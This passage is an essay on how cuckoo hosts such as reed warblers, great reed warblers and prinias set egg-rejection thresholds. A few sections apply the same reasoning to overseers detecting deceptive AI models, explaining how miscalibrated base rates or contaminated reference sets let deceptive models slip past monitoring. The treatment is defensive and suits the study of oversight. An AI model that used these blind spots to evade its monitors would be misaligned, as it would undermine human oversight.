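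Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. Øien and colleagues followed four related warbler species in the Czech Republic for up to seven years. Rejection rose and fell with parasitism when they pooled the species, but not significantly within any single species. Tolman, Campobello and colleagues (2021), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Do Not Fine-Tune Mobbing Defenses During the Breeding Season*, found that reed warblers were more likely to mob cuckoos at a parasitised site in Italy than in Finland, where no cuckoos target them. They found little sign at either site that mobbing changed over the season. Great reed warblers at three Hungarian sites rejected 71% to 82% of non-mimetic eggs, whether cuckoos parasitised more than 40% of nests or fewer than 1%. The evidence for a flexible threshold is good in reed warblers over years and between places, but much weaker over shorter periods and in other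 species.

### Recognising an egg and keeping it anyway

The fall in rejection of non-mimetic eggs is odd because some of the model eggs were plain blue, quite unlike a reed warbler's speckled green eggs. If a warbler took a blue egg as near-certain proof of a cuckoo, a lower base rate of cuckoos should hardly have mattered. Either the birds did not treat the egg as proof, or they knew it was foreign and left it for some other reason.

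Lindholm compared four British sites within about 300 km of one another. She found no parasitised nests among 329 at Llangorse Lake or 119 at Oxwich Marsh, both in Wales. At Pannel Valley, one of 327 nests (0.3%) was parasitised, although cuckoos that probably preferred other hosts were often nearby. At Wicken Fen, 9% of 809 nests were parasitised. The warblers kept more of her speckled white model eggs at sites with lower parasitism rates.

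She also found that warblers at Wicken Fen that pecked at a model egg went on to reject it. At Llangorse Lake and Pannel Valley, warblers that pecked hard at the egg had evidently noticed it, but they were about as likely to keep it as to reject it. Lindholm's explanation is that where cuckoos are absent, an odd egg is probably a reed warbler's, so the birds are less willing to put effort into removing it.

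If effort was the obstacle, the birds should reject an egg that is easier to break. At Llangorse Lake, Lindholm painted one of the host's own eggs brown. The warblers rejected it significantly more often than they had rejected the hard resin models, and about as often as warblers at Wicken Fen did. This suggests that birds at the two sites were equally good at spotting an odd egg but differed in how they responded to it. However, the painted egg was a different colour from the models as well as easier to pierce, so better detection may explain some of the extra rejections.

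In the theory's terms, the sites seem to have similar detectability but different thresholds. The results with painted eggs indicate that the threshold depends on the effort of rejection as well as the harm done by a false alarm. When rejection became easier, the warblers at Llangorse Lake rejected more eggs, even though there were no cuckoo eggs to find and each rejection lost them an egg of their own.

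Lindholm had less success making the lenient birds strict. A stuffed cuckoo at the nest had not been enough, so she tried a stronger treatment in an isolated part of the Llangorse reedbed. From the start of the breeding season she kept a stuffed cuckoo on a perch for several hours a day, with speakers playing male and female cuckoo calls, and then showed each pair a stuffed cuckoo at its nest. Rejection still did not rise. Perhaps the birds did not take a stuffed cuckoo for a real one, or needed to encounter live cuckoos before a stuffed one could alarm them. The populations may also differ in some lasting way, contrary to Lindholm's own view.

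The most direct test is to move birds between sites. Lindholm caught 35 warblers at Wicken Fen and released them at Llangorse Lake, but she saw only five again and found two nests. Each belonged to a Wicken male paired with a Llangorse female, and both pairs kept the model egg. That fits the idea that warblers adjust to their surroundings, but it is very little evidence. Three quarters of pairs at Wicken Fen accepted non-mimetic eggs in 1997, and at that rate two pairs would both accept more than half the time even if moving had no effect. Also, the Llangorse females may have made the decision, and they had not been moved.

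### Estimating a risk that cuckoos hide

A warbler must estimate the base rate before it can adjust its threshold to match. It cannot count cuckoo eggs that it fails to recognise, and it may never see the cuckoo, which visits for only seconds. If it does see the cuckoo, it may mistake it for a hawk because the two look similar.

Welbergen and Davies (2012), in *Direct and indirect assessment of parasitism risk by a cuckoo host*, distinguish direct cues of parasitism risk, such as cuckoo activity near the nest, from indirect ones, such as how close the nest is to perches where a cuckoo could watch it. Indirect cues are useful because a cuckoo cannot hide them by behaving secretively.

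Reed warblers also learn about cuckoos from their neighbours. In *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, Davies and Welbergen let reed warblers watch neighbours mob either a cuckoo or a harmless parrot. Birds that had seen neighbours mob a cuckoo mobbed cuckoos more on their own territory, but did not mob parrots more. Seeing neighbours mob a parrot did not change their mobbing of either bird.

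An experiment published in 2016 tested whether such information also affects egg rejection. It took place at Wicken Fen in 2013 and 2014, when cuckoos parasitised about 5% of nests. The researchers put a wooden cuckoo or a wooden parrot at each of 82 nests. At least two hours before or after, they put one of these models on a neighbouring territory and played recorded alarm calls to attract the pair. They then drew forty brown spots on one of the pair's own eggs with a felt-tip pen and returned three days later to see whether it had been rejected. Rejection rose only among pairs that had encountered the model cuckoo both at their own nest and on the neighbouring territory.

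Those pairs had also seen a cuckoo twice, which might have explained the result. In a second experiment with 32 pairs, some saw a cuckoo twice at their own nest, while others saw one once at their own nest and once at a neighbour's. The second group still rejected more often (p = 0.034).

The theory can explain why a second source helped. Suppose that each kind of sighting is three times as likely at a parasitised nest as at an unparasitised one, and that rejection breaks even when the probability of parasitism is 19%. From a base rate of 5%, one sighting raises that probability to about 14%, still too low to justify rejection, while two independent sightings raise it to 32%. From a base rate of 22%, one sighting raises it to 46%. The difference in base rates would explain why the stuffed cuckoo had an effect in the 1980s but not in later years. A second sighting at the same nest adds less,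 because both may have the same innocent cause, such as a hawk or a cuckoo that only inspects the clutch. An alarm at a neighbouring nest makes it more likely that a cuckoo is laying in the area.

This result rests on small numbers, since only 14 pairs in the first experiment and eight in the second removed an egg. Øien and colleagues also found that rejection was lower in years when hosts nested more densely, the opposite of what shared alarms should produce. The two experiments offer some evidence on false alarms, because three of the 22 pairs lost only unmarked eggs and kept the spotted one. If the warblers removed those eggs, they sometimes throw out the wrong egg when the clutch contains an odd one.

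The findings also suggest why cuckoos lay so quickly. A cuckoo that hosts catch at one nest may alert their neighbours, whose nests she may want to lay in later. Secrecy protects the egg she is laying and keeps the neighbours' estimate of the risk low.

### When cuckoos come back

A flexible threshold is useful because cuckoos come and go, and a warbler at a small, isolated site cannot predict next year's parasitism from this year's. Lindholm simulated a cuckoo population founded by a single female on an isolated reedbed, with chance births and deaths. In half of the 500 runs, the population died out within five years. Llangorse Lake would hold only about five female cuckoos, so a colony there could easily disappear. The next founder might then take a long time to arrive, since cuckoos breed on average 27 km from where they hatched.

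The threshold may follow the risk too slowly. Thorogood and Davies point out that as cuckoos become rare, more hosts have no experience of them, and populations that have relaxed their defences are vulnerable if cuckoos return. Turnover makes this worse, because only a third to a half of adult reed warblers survive from one year to the next. After five low-risk years, no more than about 4% of the adults from the last dangerous season would still be alive. This may explain why, by 2012, a cuckoo at the nest no longer made warblers more likely to reject mimetic eggs (bottom row of the Wicken table).

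The risk of parasitism can rise quickly. Cuckoos parasitised 1% of the Wicken nests in 2012 and 5% (10 of the 195 checked) in 2013. That was still well below the 1985 level, but a warbler relying on the previous year's rate would have underestimated the risk fivefold. Thorogood and Davies suggest that defences could recover faster if other birds learn from the few experienced ones. The evidence for such learning is stronger for mobbing than for egg rejection.

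### A base rate estimated from past detections

An overseer of AI models could fall into a similar trap by estimating how common deception is only from the deceptive models already caught. A low count may mean that deceptive models are rare or that the threshold is too lenient to catch them. If the overseer assumes they are rare and applies the rule for the best threshold, the new threshold will be even more lenient and will catch fewer.

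Suppose 10% of the models in every batch are deceptive, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the overseer starts with the correct base rate. After each batch, investigation clears the honest models that the test flagged. The overseer then uses the share of models confirmed deceptive as the new base rate and resets the threshold to match. The table shows the share of deceptive models caught in successive batches.

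| Batch | Detectability of 2 | Detectability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 69% |
| 2 | 82% | 54% |
| 4 | 81% | 35% |
| 6 | 81% | 18% |
| 8 | 81% | 3% |

The error settles at a harmless size with the better test, but with the weaker one, the overseer has almost stopped catching deceptive models by the eighth batch and believes that deception has nearly vanished. An overseer who counted every flagged model as deceptive, without later investigation, would overestimate the base rate. Even with the better test, that estimate would pass 50% by the fourth batch.

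The overseer could correct the count by dividing it by the hit rate. For example, 69 confirmed cases at a hit rate of 69% imply 100 deceptive models. But the hit rate is hard to know without models that are reliably labelled as deceptive. Biologists solved the equivalent problem by putting resin eggs in nests. An overseer could insert models trained to deceive, though these may differ from models that became deceptive without such training, just as resin eggs differ from real ones. Another option is to investigate a random sample of the models that passed.

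Lindholm's pecking warblers suggest keeping recognition separate from rejection as a further safeguard. An overseer who has become lenient about discarding models can still record how many exceed a fixed, stricter level of suspicion. A rise in that number is a warning that does not depend on how many models were discarded.

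## Great reed warblers: learning, experience and the cost of starting again

A host judges eggs against a template of what its own eggs look like, but a female breeding for the first time has not yet seen any of her own. Much of the evidence on how birds acquire this template comes from the great reed warbler, a larger relative of the reed warbler and another regular host of the common cuckoo.

### Young and old females in Japan

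*Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1995) describes three breeding seasons in reedbeds near Nagano, in central Japan. (Many biologists now treat the Japanese birds as a separate species, the oriental reed warbler.) Cuckoos laid in about a fifth of the nests in the first two years and in 8% in the third. The researchers also added cuckoo eggs, clay models and painted warbler eggs to other nests.

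| Foreign egg | Rejected | Average days to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Real cuckoo egg | 48 of 78 (61.5%) | 3.7 |
| Clay model of a cuckoo egg | 26 of 35 (74%) | 2.8 |
| Warbler egg painted light brown | 55 of 70 (79%) | 2.1 |
| Warbler egg painted dark brown | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1.5 |

The birds rejected an egg more often, and sooner, the less it resembled their own. Since 94% rejected the dark brown egg, few females can have been incapable of rejection. Each female probably has her own threshold, and a well-matched egg falls below the thresholds of more females.

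Young females accepted most of the real cuckoo eggs they received. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, estimated age from the ragged tail feathers that many yearlings keep. Of 19 females with such feathers, 13 accepted the cuckoo egg, compared with 9 of 30 without them. Yearlings also start breeding later than older birds, and rejections fell from 21 of 24 nests early in the season to 10 of 33 in the middle. They then rose to 8 of 8 at the end, when most nests are second attempts. The risk of parasitism hardly changed over the season, so it cannot explain this pattern.

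Young females also laid more variable clutches, but this doesn't seem to explain why they accepted foreign eggs. An odd egg might be harder to spot among eggs that already differ, yet females with more variable clutches seemed more likely to reject one. When the researchers gave mid-season females a light brown egg, all nine females with the most variable clutches rejected it. Lotem and colleagues had no explanation for this.

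### Two experiments on learning

The researchers then tested whether a female has to see her own eggs before she can recognise a foreign one. At some nests they swapped a single egg for a dark brown one on the fifth morning of laying, after the female had seen several of her own. At others they replaced every egg with a brown one soon after she laid it, so she hardly saw her own. Early breeders, most of them experienced, rejected brown eggs in 19 of 19 cases in the first group and 18 of 19 in the second. Among mid-season breeders, 12 of 13 rejected them in the first group, but only 10 of 17 in the second.

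After twelve females had incubated a full brown clutch for three days, the researchers gave each female back one of her original eggs. Three of the four early breeders threw out all the brown eggs within 36 hours. Only one of the eight mid-season breeders threw them all out, and she took more than 72 hours. The early breeders probably matched the returned egg to a memory from an earlier year.

In the second experiment, the researchers let females incubate their own eggs, then removed the clutch and put a light brown egg in the replacement nest. Among mid-season breeders, 20 of 22 rejected it, compared with 22 of 32 that received the same type of egg in their first nest (p = 0.05). Early breeders showed no improvement. The mid-season birds were a little older by the second attempt, so maturation might explain their higher rejection rate, but it cannot explain the first experiment's result,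 because that experiment compared birds at the same stage.

One prediction failed. If young females learn whatever eggs they see in their first nest, those that saw only brown eggs should later have rejected their own, but none did. They may have learned what their own eggs looked like in the short time before each was swapped, or they may have an inborn preference for eggs of roughly the right kind.

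Birds of known age in Hungary give similar results. For *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014) put a foreign egg into empty nests before laying began and another into the same nests once the clutch was complete. Only one of eight first-time breeders ejected foreign eggs, and she ejected both. The 11 older females ejected more. Four accepted the first egg and rejected the second, and none did the reverse. These samples are small, and older birds may also be stricter because they have seen more cuckoos. Studies of several other host species, and one of great reed warblers at a site farther north, found no effect of age.

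### A balance of costs or an evolutionary lag

Novice females tolerate odd eggs even though a cuckoo chick will destroy their brood. The traditional explanation is evolutionary lag. Cuckoos and hosts are in an arms race, and hosts accept cuckoo eggs because there has not yet been enough time for natural selection to spread or perfect rejection.

Lotem and colleagues argue instead that tolerance in novices balances two risks. A female who took her first egg as the standard might eject her own later eggs if they came out darker or lighter. By waiting until she has seen the full range of her eggs, she avoids these false alarms but may accept a cuckoo egg in the meantime.

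Their model works out how often a rejecter must make mistakes before accepting becomes the better policy. Let *p* be the parasitism rate, X the clutch size and *e* the probability that a rejecter picks the wrong egg, whether or not a cuckoo has laid. In an unparasitised nest a mistake loses one egg. In a parasitised nest a correct rejection saves X − 1 eggs, because the cuckoo has already removed one. The two policies pay equally well when

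(1 − p) × e = p × (1 − e) × (X − 1),

which gives

**e = p(X − 1) / [1 + p(X − 2)].**

| Parasitism rate | Error rate above which accepting is better (clutch of five) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 6% | 20% |
| 15% | 41% |
| 20% | 50% |

These limits are far more generous than Lindholm's for reed warblers, mainly because this model assumes that a rejecter removes the cuckoo egg unless she picks one of her own. Lindholm's rejecter found the cuckoo egg only 19% of the time.

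The argument depends on which parasitism rate shaped the birds' behaviour. At the Nagano site the three-year average was about 15%, so novices would have to err about 41% of the time for acceptance to be the better strategy. Lotem and colleagues think the rate across the region is more like 1% to 6%, in which case an error rate of 20% or less would be enough. They could not measure novices' error rate because they found no way to make young females attempt rejection. From eggs that disappeared and nests that hosts abandoned, they estimated that mistaken ejections occurred in fewer than 14% of unparasitised nests and mistaken desertions in fewer than 5%, but those limits mostly reflect older birds, which had already learned.

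Cowbird hosts fit the balance-of-costs account. Many reject 80% to 100% of parasitic eggs, and some seem to learn from the first egg they lay. Cowbird eggs usually look very different from the host's and parasitism is often common, so quick learning carries little risk of false alarms and prevents many misses.

The formula fits Hungary less well. At the main study site, cuckoos lay in around 64% of great reed warbler nests. At that rate, the formula would favour acceptance only if rejecters erred 88% of the time, yet the hosts accept about two thirds of real cuckoo eggs. One reason is that these eggs closely resemble the hosts' own. Honza and Moskát (2005), in *Antiparasite behaviour in response to experimental brood parasitism*, found that hosts at the same site accepted only about a quarter of less accurate model eggs. They also suggest that birds keep arriving from areas without cuckoos,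 which would slow the evolution of better defences. Lotem and colleagues concede some evolutionary lag in Japan too, since nobody had seen cuckoos at the Nagano site 30 years earlier. There is fairly strong evidence that novices need to learn, but nobody knows whether they tolerate foreign eggs for the best length of time.

### Matching a template or finding the odd one out

A host can identify a foreign egg by comparing each egg with its template, or by comparing the eggs with one another and rejecting the one that differs most. The second method requires no memory, but it works only while most of the eggs are the host's own.

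Great reed warblers appear to use both methods. Researchers in Hungary drew large brown spots on every egg in nine clutches, so no egg stood out, and the hosts still rejected some of the eggs at three nests. At 30 other nests, the researchers drew spots on all but one egg. The hosts rejected spotted eggs at eight of these nests, but at four (13%) they threw out the only unaltered egg. At two of those four, they also removed spotted eggs. No eggs disappeared from 25 control nests.

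Ruiz-Raya and Soler conclude that most host species rely mainly on templates, though some combine the two methods. They add that as the share of foreign eggs in a clutch rises, hosts become less likely to reject an egg and need a larger difference before they do.

Both methods are more reliable when the foreign egg is a poor match. Honza and Moskát found that the host removed its own egg instead of the foreign one in only one of 66 ejections, and the Japanese rate was below 1%. But they cite a 1944 Hungarian study that reported such mistakes in 28% of ejections, and they attribute the difference to the much better mimicry of real Hungarian cuckoo eggs. The 28% figure is close to the 30% error rate in Davies's calculation for reed warblers, but it covers only parasitised nests.

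Hosts may respond to the direction of a difference as well as its size. Besides the thrushes that reject browner eggs and tolerate bluer ones, Ruiz-Raya and Soler list the chalk-browed mockingbird, a cowbird host with the same bias. Great reed warblers and common redstarts also seem to judge eggs by their position on the natural scale from blue-green to brown.

A one-directional rule can be sound under the theory of the best threshold, which compares likelihoods rather than distances. If parasitic eggs are usually browner than the host's, a very brown egg has a high likelihood ratio, while an equally unusual blue one may have a low ratio. The rule leaves the host vulnerable to any parasite whose eggs differ in the other direction. A biologist who tests only blue eggs could also mistake a strict host for a lenient one.

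### How an obvious foreign egg changes the threshold

Experience can also change a bird's threshold within a single round of laying. In *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs*, Hauber, Moskát and Bán (2006) altered great reed warblers' own eggs. They made near-mimics by adding spots to some eggs while leaving the background colour visible, and they covered the background of others completely. Hosts typically accepted a spotted egg, but they rejected it if they had already encountered and rejected a completely covered one.

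The spotted egg looked the same in both cases, so the result suggests that the birds applied a stricter threshold. An obvious foreign egg is evidence that a cuckoo is active at the nest, and in Hungary cuckoos often lay more than once in the same nest. The second test covered only birds that had rejected the first egg, which might have selected strict individuals, but this probably had little effect because nearly all great reed warblers reject an egg whose colour is completely hidden. As with the stuffed cuckoo at Wicken Fen, better detection may also explain part of the change.

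Grey bushchats in China respond similarly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, found that the birds rejected 93.3% of plain white eggs from another species but only 5.6% of blue model eggs. They were more likely to reject a blue egg after rejecting a white one.

Hosts do not always become stricter after encountering a foreign egg. In *Foreign egg retention by avian hosts in repeated brood parasitism*, Moskát, Hauber and colleagues (2013) dyed one or all of the eggs in great reed warbler nests yellow, then changed the arrangement three days later. Hosts ejected between 26% and 53% of the foreign eggs in the first stage and almost none in the second. Birds that first saw yellow eggs at the later date also rejected few, so the hosts need not have learned to treat yellow eggs as their own. Films showed hosts pecking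 the eggs as often in the second stage as in the first, so they could still recognise them. Incubation was under way by the second stage, when few cuckoos lay and a newly laid cuckoo egg is less likely to hatch in time, so both the base rate of parasitism and the harm from missing a cuckoo egg had fallen.

### Abandoning the whole clutch

A host can also reject a cuckoo egg by deserting the nest, along with any eggs of her own, and laying again elsewhere. She must know which egg is foreign to eject it, but she can desert if she only suspects that one of them is. This may be why desertion is more common where mimicry is good. At the Hungarian site, hosts deserted in response to 20% of real cuckoo eggs and ejected 12%. In Japan, where mimicry was poorer, they ejected 37 cuckoo eggs and deserted nine nests.

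How much a female loses by mistakenly deserting a clutch depends on how many young her next nest is likely to fledge. In Lotem and colleagues' sample, 20 of 44 undisturbed, unparasitised nests fledged young, averaging 3.9 per successful nest and 1.77 per nest overall. Replacement nests did nearly as well: 13 of 25 fledged young, averaging 3.23 per successful nest and 1.68 overall. The researchers found replacement nests for 66 of 83 females that had lost or deserted a clutch, about 80%, and probably missed some.

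These figures give a break-even point for desertion. Let V be the average yield of an unparasitised nest and *v* the average yield of starting again, including the chance that the female never does. Deserting an unparasitised nest loses V − v. Deserting a parasitised one gains *v*, because the cuckoo would have left nothing. Desertion is therefore the better choice when the probability of parasitism exceeds

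**(V − v)/V = 1 − v/V.**

| Chance of a new attempt | Probability of parasitism above which desertion is better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 0% | never |

A female who is sure to nest again can desert on slight suspicion, but one with only an even chance of nesting again should desert only if a cuckoo has probably laid. The table assumes that cuckoos never parasitise the new nest. If they succeeded in 15% of replacement nests, the break-even probability in the second row would rise from 24% to 36%. It would rise further if late young survive less well or if the extra effort harms the mother's later breeding, both of which Lotem and colleagues consider possible. Mid-season females were also more likely than early ones to lay a smaller replacement clutch, so a false alarm may have harmed the youngest birds more.

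A few hosts reject parasites at the chick stage. Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, abandon about 40% of the chicks of their main cuckoo parasite. By then the cuckoo has evicted the parents' own young, so they lose nothing by abandoning the nest and can breed again sooner. But if they mistakenly abandon a nest that holds their own young, those chicks starve.

Most cuckoo hosts never reject chicks, and Lotem argued in 1993 that learning to recognise them would do more harm than good. A cuckoo egg usually lies among the host's own eggs, so a novice who learns from a parasitised clutch should come to accept both kinds. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so a novice who learned from it would accept only cuckoo chicks and reject her own young every year afterwards. A host could avoid this mistake by using a cue that doesn't require knowing what her own chicks look like, such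 as a chick being alone.

### When the reference examples are wrong

An overseer who compares a suspected model with models believed to be honest is also using a template, and it is only as good as those models. The set may include deceptive models, or it may be too narrow to show how much honest models vary.

Suppose deceptive models score two standard deviations higher than honest ones on average, and the overseer sets the threshold so that it flags 5% of the reference set. If all the reference models are honest, the test catches 64% of deceptive models. If 10% of the reference models are deceptive, their high scores push the threshold up, and the test catches only 39%. The false-alarm rate among honest models also falls, from 5% to about 1%, so the overseer might mistake the contaminated test for an unusually good one.

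A narrow reference set causes more false alarms. If the reference models vary only half as much as honest models in general, perhaps because they all come from one training method, a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest models will flag about 21%. The overseer is then like a warbler that has seen only her first egg. Comparing models within one batch requires no reference set, but if most of the batch is deceptive, the honest model may look odd.

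The Hungarian experiments suggest that a clear case of deception should make an overseer stricter with borderline models from the same training process, if the same cause could have affected them all. Such a case would also be a reason to recheck any reference models from that process.

The novices' tolerance is harder for overseers to copy. A female warbler who raises a cuckoo in her first year may breed again with a better template. An overseer with few trustworthy reference models can be as lenient only if missing a deceptive model would do limited and recoverable harm. Otherwise, it would be safer to restrict borderline models while collecting more varied reference models and checking their honesty with a method other than the test they will calibrate.

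## Cuckoo finches and other parasites: how the contest evolves

The resemblance between parasitic eggs and a host's own can change over many generations, and the host's best threshold changes with it.

### The cycle of rejection and mimicry

Davies starts the cycle with a host that accepts every egg and a cuckoo whose egg looks nothing like the host's. Parasitism favors hosts that reject odd eggs, so rejection spreads. Cuckoos whose eggs look more like the host's then have more surviving young, and mimicry improves.

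Mimicry makes foreign eggs harder to detect, which leads to more false alarms. Suppose a host's own eggs and foreign eggs differ by two standard deviations on average, and the host's threshold rejects 84% of foreign eggs. It will also reject 16% of the host's own. If mimicry halves the difference, a host that still rejects 84% of foreign eggs will reject half of its own. Accepting eggs can then become the better policy again if parasitism is below the break-even frequency. The cycle may stop there, with a good mimic and a tolerant host, or the cuckoos may switch to a species that does not yet reject eggs.

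Several observations fit this account. Birds that nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds are unsuitable hosts for cuckoos, and they rarely reject odd eggs, so rejection seems to have evolved in response to parasitism. The common cuckoo has at least 15 egg types in Europe, and they match the hosts' eggs best where hosts discriminate most. The exception is the type laid in the nests of dunnocks, which tolerate odd eggs. It doesn't match in colour.

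Cuckoos may also have favoured mimicry by removing one another's eggs. A nest has room for only one cuckoo chick, so a second cuckoo would gain by removing the first one's egg, and a mimetic egg would be harder for her to find. But second cuckoos visited only 14% of parasitised reed warbler nests at Davies's site, whereas the warblers rejected non-mimetic eggs at 69% of nests. Rejection by hosts was probably the stronger pressure there. Australia may be different, since one cuckoo there lays highly mimetic eggs even though researchers found no hosts that reject odd eggs.

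### Lag or equilibrium

The dunnock's tolerance is puzzling because cuckoos parasitise it about as often as they parasitise hosts that reject. Many other hosts are also tolerant. Davies found that 26% of cuckoo hosts (15 of 58) and 53% of cowbird hosts (27 of 51) rejected fewer than a quarter of non-mimetic eggs. The lag explanation is that these species are at an early stage of the cycle and would do better to reject. Alternatively, accepting may already be their best policy, in which case the contest has reached an equilibrium.

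The best evidence for lag comes from North America, where brown-headed cowbirds have spread over the past two centuries as people cleared the forests. Hosoi and Rothstein, whose work Davies describes, compared grassland species that cowbirds had long exploited with forest species that had met them only recently. The old hosts rejected more eggs. Among them, species that lost more young to cowbirds also rejected more eggs, but the new hosts showed no such pattern. If acceptance depended only on its present advantages and disadvantages, the length of exposure should not matter.

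Changes within one species are harder to interpret. In Spain, magpies' rejection of non-mimetic eggs rose by 28% in nine years, while parasitism by great spotted cuckoos rose from 40% to 60% of nests. That could be evolution, or individual magpies could have become stricter, as reed warblers seem to do.

The main theoretical argument for equilibrium is a model by Takasu and colleagues that tracks both cuckoo numbers and host behaviour. As rejection spreads, cuckoos raise fewer young and become rarer. Parasitism can then fall below the break-even frequency while some hosts still accept cuckoo eggs, so accepters and rejecters persist together. Takasu later extended the model to a parasite with many host species. In that version, the species that suffer most evolve rejection, the parasite declines, and the remaining species no longer gain by rejecting.

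Some hosts also have practical reasons to accept a parasite's egg. Birds with small bills struggle to eject a thick-shelled cowbird egg, so they must either keep the egg or desert the nest. In Australia, a splendid fairy-wren that raises a cuckoo often has time to breed again in the same season, which reduces the harm from a miss. Davies points out that this doesn't explain why the wren raises the cuckoo at all.

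Both explanations fit the pattern among cowbird hosts, which tend to reject either nearly all foreign eggs or hardly any. Only 5 of 51 species fall in between, compared with 17 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Under the lag explanation, heavy parasitism by cowbirds makes rejection spread quickly through a species once it appears, so few species are seen partway through the change. Takasu's extended model predicts a similar split at equilibrium. Davies concludes that some hosts are probably lagging and others are at equilibrium. A lenient threshold in nature may therefore be the best one available, or selection may not yet have corrected it.

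### Eggs as signatures

The cuckoo finch, a small African parasite, has had much longer to go through this cycle. Its lineage split from its nearest relatives' about 20 million years ago. In southern Zambia, its most common host is the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler. It parasitises about 19% of prinia nests there, and its chicks usually outcompete all the host's young for food.

Prinia eggs vary greatly in colour and pattern between females, but each female lays the same type all her life, so her eggs serve as a signature. Cuckoo finch eggs vary almost as much, and each female cuckoo finch also lays only one type. In an interview with the Royal Society, the biologists Eleanor Caves and Claire Spottiswoode said that cuckoo finches appear to lay haphazardly, so even a good forgery often ends up among eggs it doesn't match. They also found that parasitised species combine colours and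 markings less predictably, on average, than related species without parasites, which makes their signatures harder to forge.

In more than 100 experiments published in 2010, Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens moved an egg from one prinia nest to another to test how the birds use these signatures. According to the University of Cambridge, the prinias relied on the features of colour and pattern that differ most between their own eggs and real cuckoo finch eggs. In theory, this is the best strategy, because those features have the highest likelihood ratios. Yet for reasons nobody has explained, prinias seem to ignore the best clue, the fine scribbled lines that occur on their eggs but never on a cuckoo finch's.

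Egg signatures also occur outside Africa. According to another University of Cambridge account, Mary Caswell Stoddard, Rebecca Kilner and Christopher Town used pattern-recognition software to analyse the eggs of eight species that host the common cuckoo. The hosts that faced the closest mimicry had the most recognisable egg patterns. Some species laid very uniform clutches, some laid eggs that differed greatly between females, and some laid eggs with complex markings. Several combined two of these strategies, but none used all three.

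A host whose eggs are easy to tell from other females' eggs has less need to discriminate finely. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three warblers at the Zambian site. They measured variety as the average difference between two females' eggs across ten features of colour and pattern. Prinias had the most varied eggs, at 0.65, but a foreign egg had to differ more before they rejected it. Red-faced cisticolas had the least varied eggs, at 0.38, and discriminated most finely. Rattling cisticolas were intermediate in both.

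In the researchers' simulations of parasitism, the two current hosts, prinias and red-faced cisticolas, gained about equally from their defences. The comparison covers few species, and the simulation for red-faced cisticolas used only seven real cuckoo finch eggs. Still, the result suggests that a host can compensate for crude discrimination by having eggs that are harder to match.

### Laying twice in the same nest

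Prinias also adjust their threshold, and a parasite can exploit this. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, researchers showed pairs a model bird near the nest and gave them a foreign egg. Pairs rejected the egg in 58% of cases after seeing a female cuckoo finch and in 63% after seeing a female bishop, a harmless bird that closely resembles the female cuckoo finch. They rejected it in only 39% after seeing a male bishop, which looks different. Each group had only 16 to 18 pairs, but the result suggests that prinias become stricter after seeing an apparent parasite.

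More foreign eggs in the nest have the opposite effect. Stevens, Troscianko and Spottiswoode (2013), in *Repeated targeting of the same hosts by a brood parasite*, replaced several eggs at once in 48 prinia nests, so that foreign eggs equalled or outnumbered the host's own. The hosts accepted every egg at 17 nests. At 25 others they removed every foreign egg and kept all their own, even when their own were in the minority. Only three hosts threw out an egg of their own, and in each case the foreign eggs matched theirs very closely in colour. Prinias evidently remember what their eggs look like and do not simply reject the odd one out.

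The researchers then combined most of these trials with earlier ones in which they had replaced a single egg, and used the results to estimate how prinias would treat real cuckoo finch eggs. For eggs very close to the host's in colour, the estimated probability of rejection was 0.64 with three host eggs to one foreign egg, but 0.09 with two foreign eggs to one host egg. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.29 to 0.89 and 0.01 to 0.45 respectively.

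Stevens and colleagues think that hosts compare each egg with an imperfect memory of their own eggs and also consider how many eggs match that memory. When few match, only a large difference is reliable evidence that an egg is foreign. A more lenient threshold may also be best in this case because missing a foreign egg does less harm when few of the host's own eggs remain to be saved.

Cuckoo finches behave as if they benefit from this. Of 62 parasitised prinia nests with a known final clutch, 61% held two eggs from the same cuckoo finch and another 5% held three. Parasitic eggs outnumbered host eggs in 42 nests, 36 of which had no host eggs left. A shortage of nests probably doesn't explain the repeated laying, because prinias are abundant and most of their nests escape parasitism. Laying twice is also less wasteful for a cuckoo finch than for a common cuckoo, whose chick would evict the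 other. Of the 13 nests that the researchers followed until shortly before the chicks left, 11 held two cuckoo finch chicks. But the tactic helps only when the egg already matches the host's fairly well, which the researchers estimate is true of about a quarter of breeding attempts.

### A host that makes fewer errors of both kinds

The eggs of the zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, fall into six distinct types. The background is blue or white, and the markings are pale speckles, dark speckles or pale blotches. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such categories help a host avoid both errors.

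Researchers replaced one egg with another female's at 90 zitting cisticola nests. The hosts rejected 51 of the 52 eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 of the same type. They made one false alarm. They missed 40% of the foreign eggs, mostly because the researchers often had to use eggs of the host's own type. If six types were equally common, a random egg would match the host's only one time in six.

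To correct for this, Dixit and colleagues used the experiments to predict how hosts would respond to randomly chosen eggs. Zitting cisticolas would accept 15.2% of real cuckoo finch eggs, compared with 34.7% for prinias, whose eggs vary continuously. They would also reject 11.0% of their own eggs, slightly less than croaking cisticolas and far less than prinias and red-faced cisticolas. The experiments produced only a single false alarm, well below the predicted 11% rate, so the absolute figures are less reliable than the ranking.

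If zitting cisticolas merely had a stricter threshold than prinias, they would miss fewer foreign eggs but reject more of their own. Their advantage comes from greater detectability. By the standard formula, the predicted error rates correspond to a detectability of about 2.3 for zitting cisticolas and less than 1.6 for prinias. (The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions, so these are rough equivalents.)

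A host's own eggs differ only slightly from her template. If eggs vary continuously across the population, foreign eggs can differ from it by any amount, and many fall within the range of her own. But if eggs come in distinct types, most foreign eggs differ greatly and few differ moderately, so the host can set her threshold in that gap, keeping her own eggs and rejecting nearly every foreign egg of another type.

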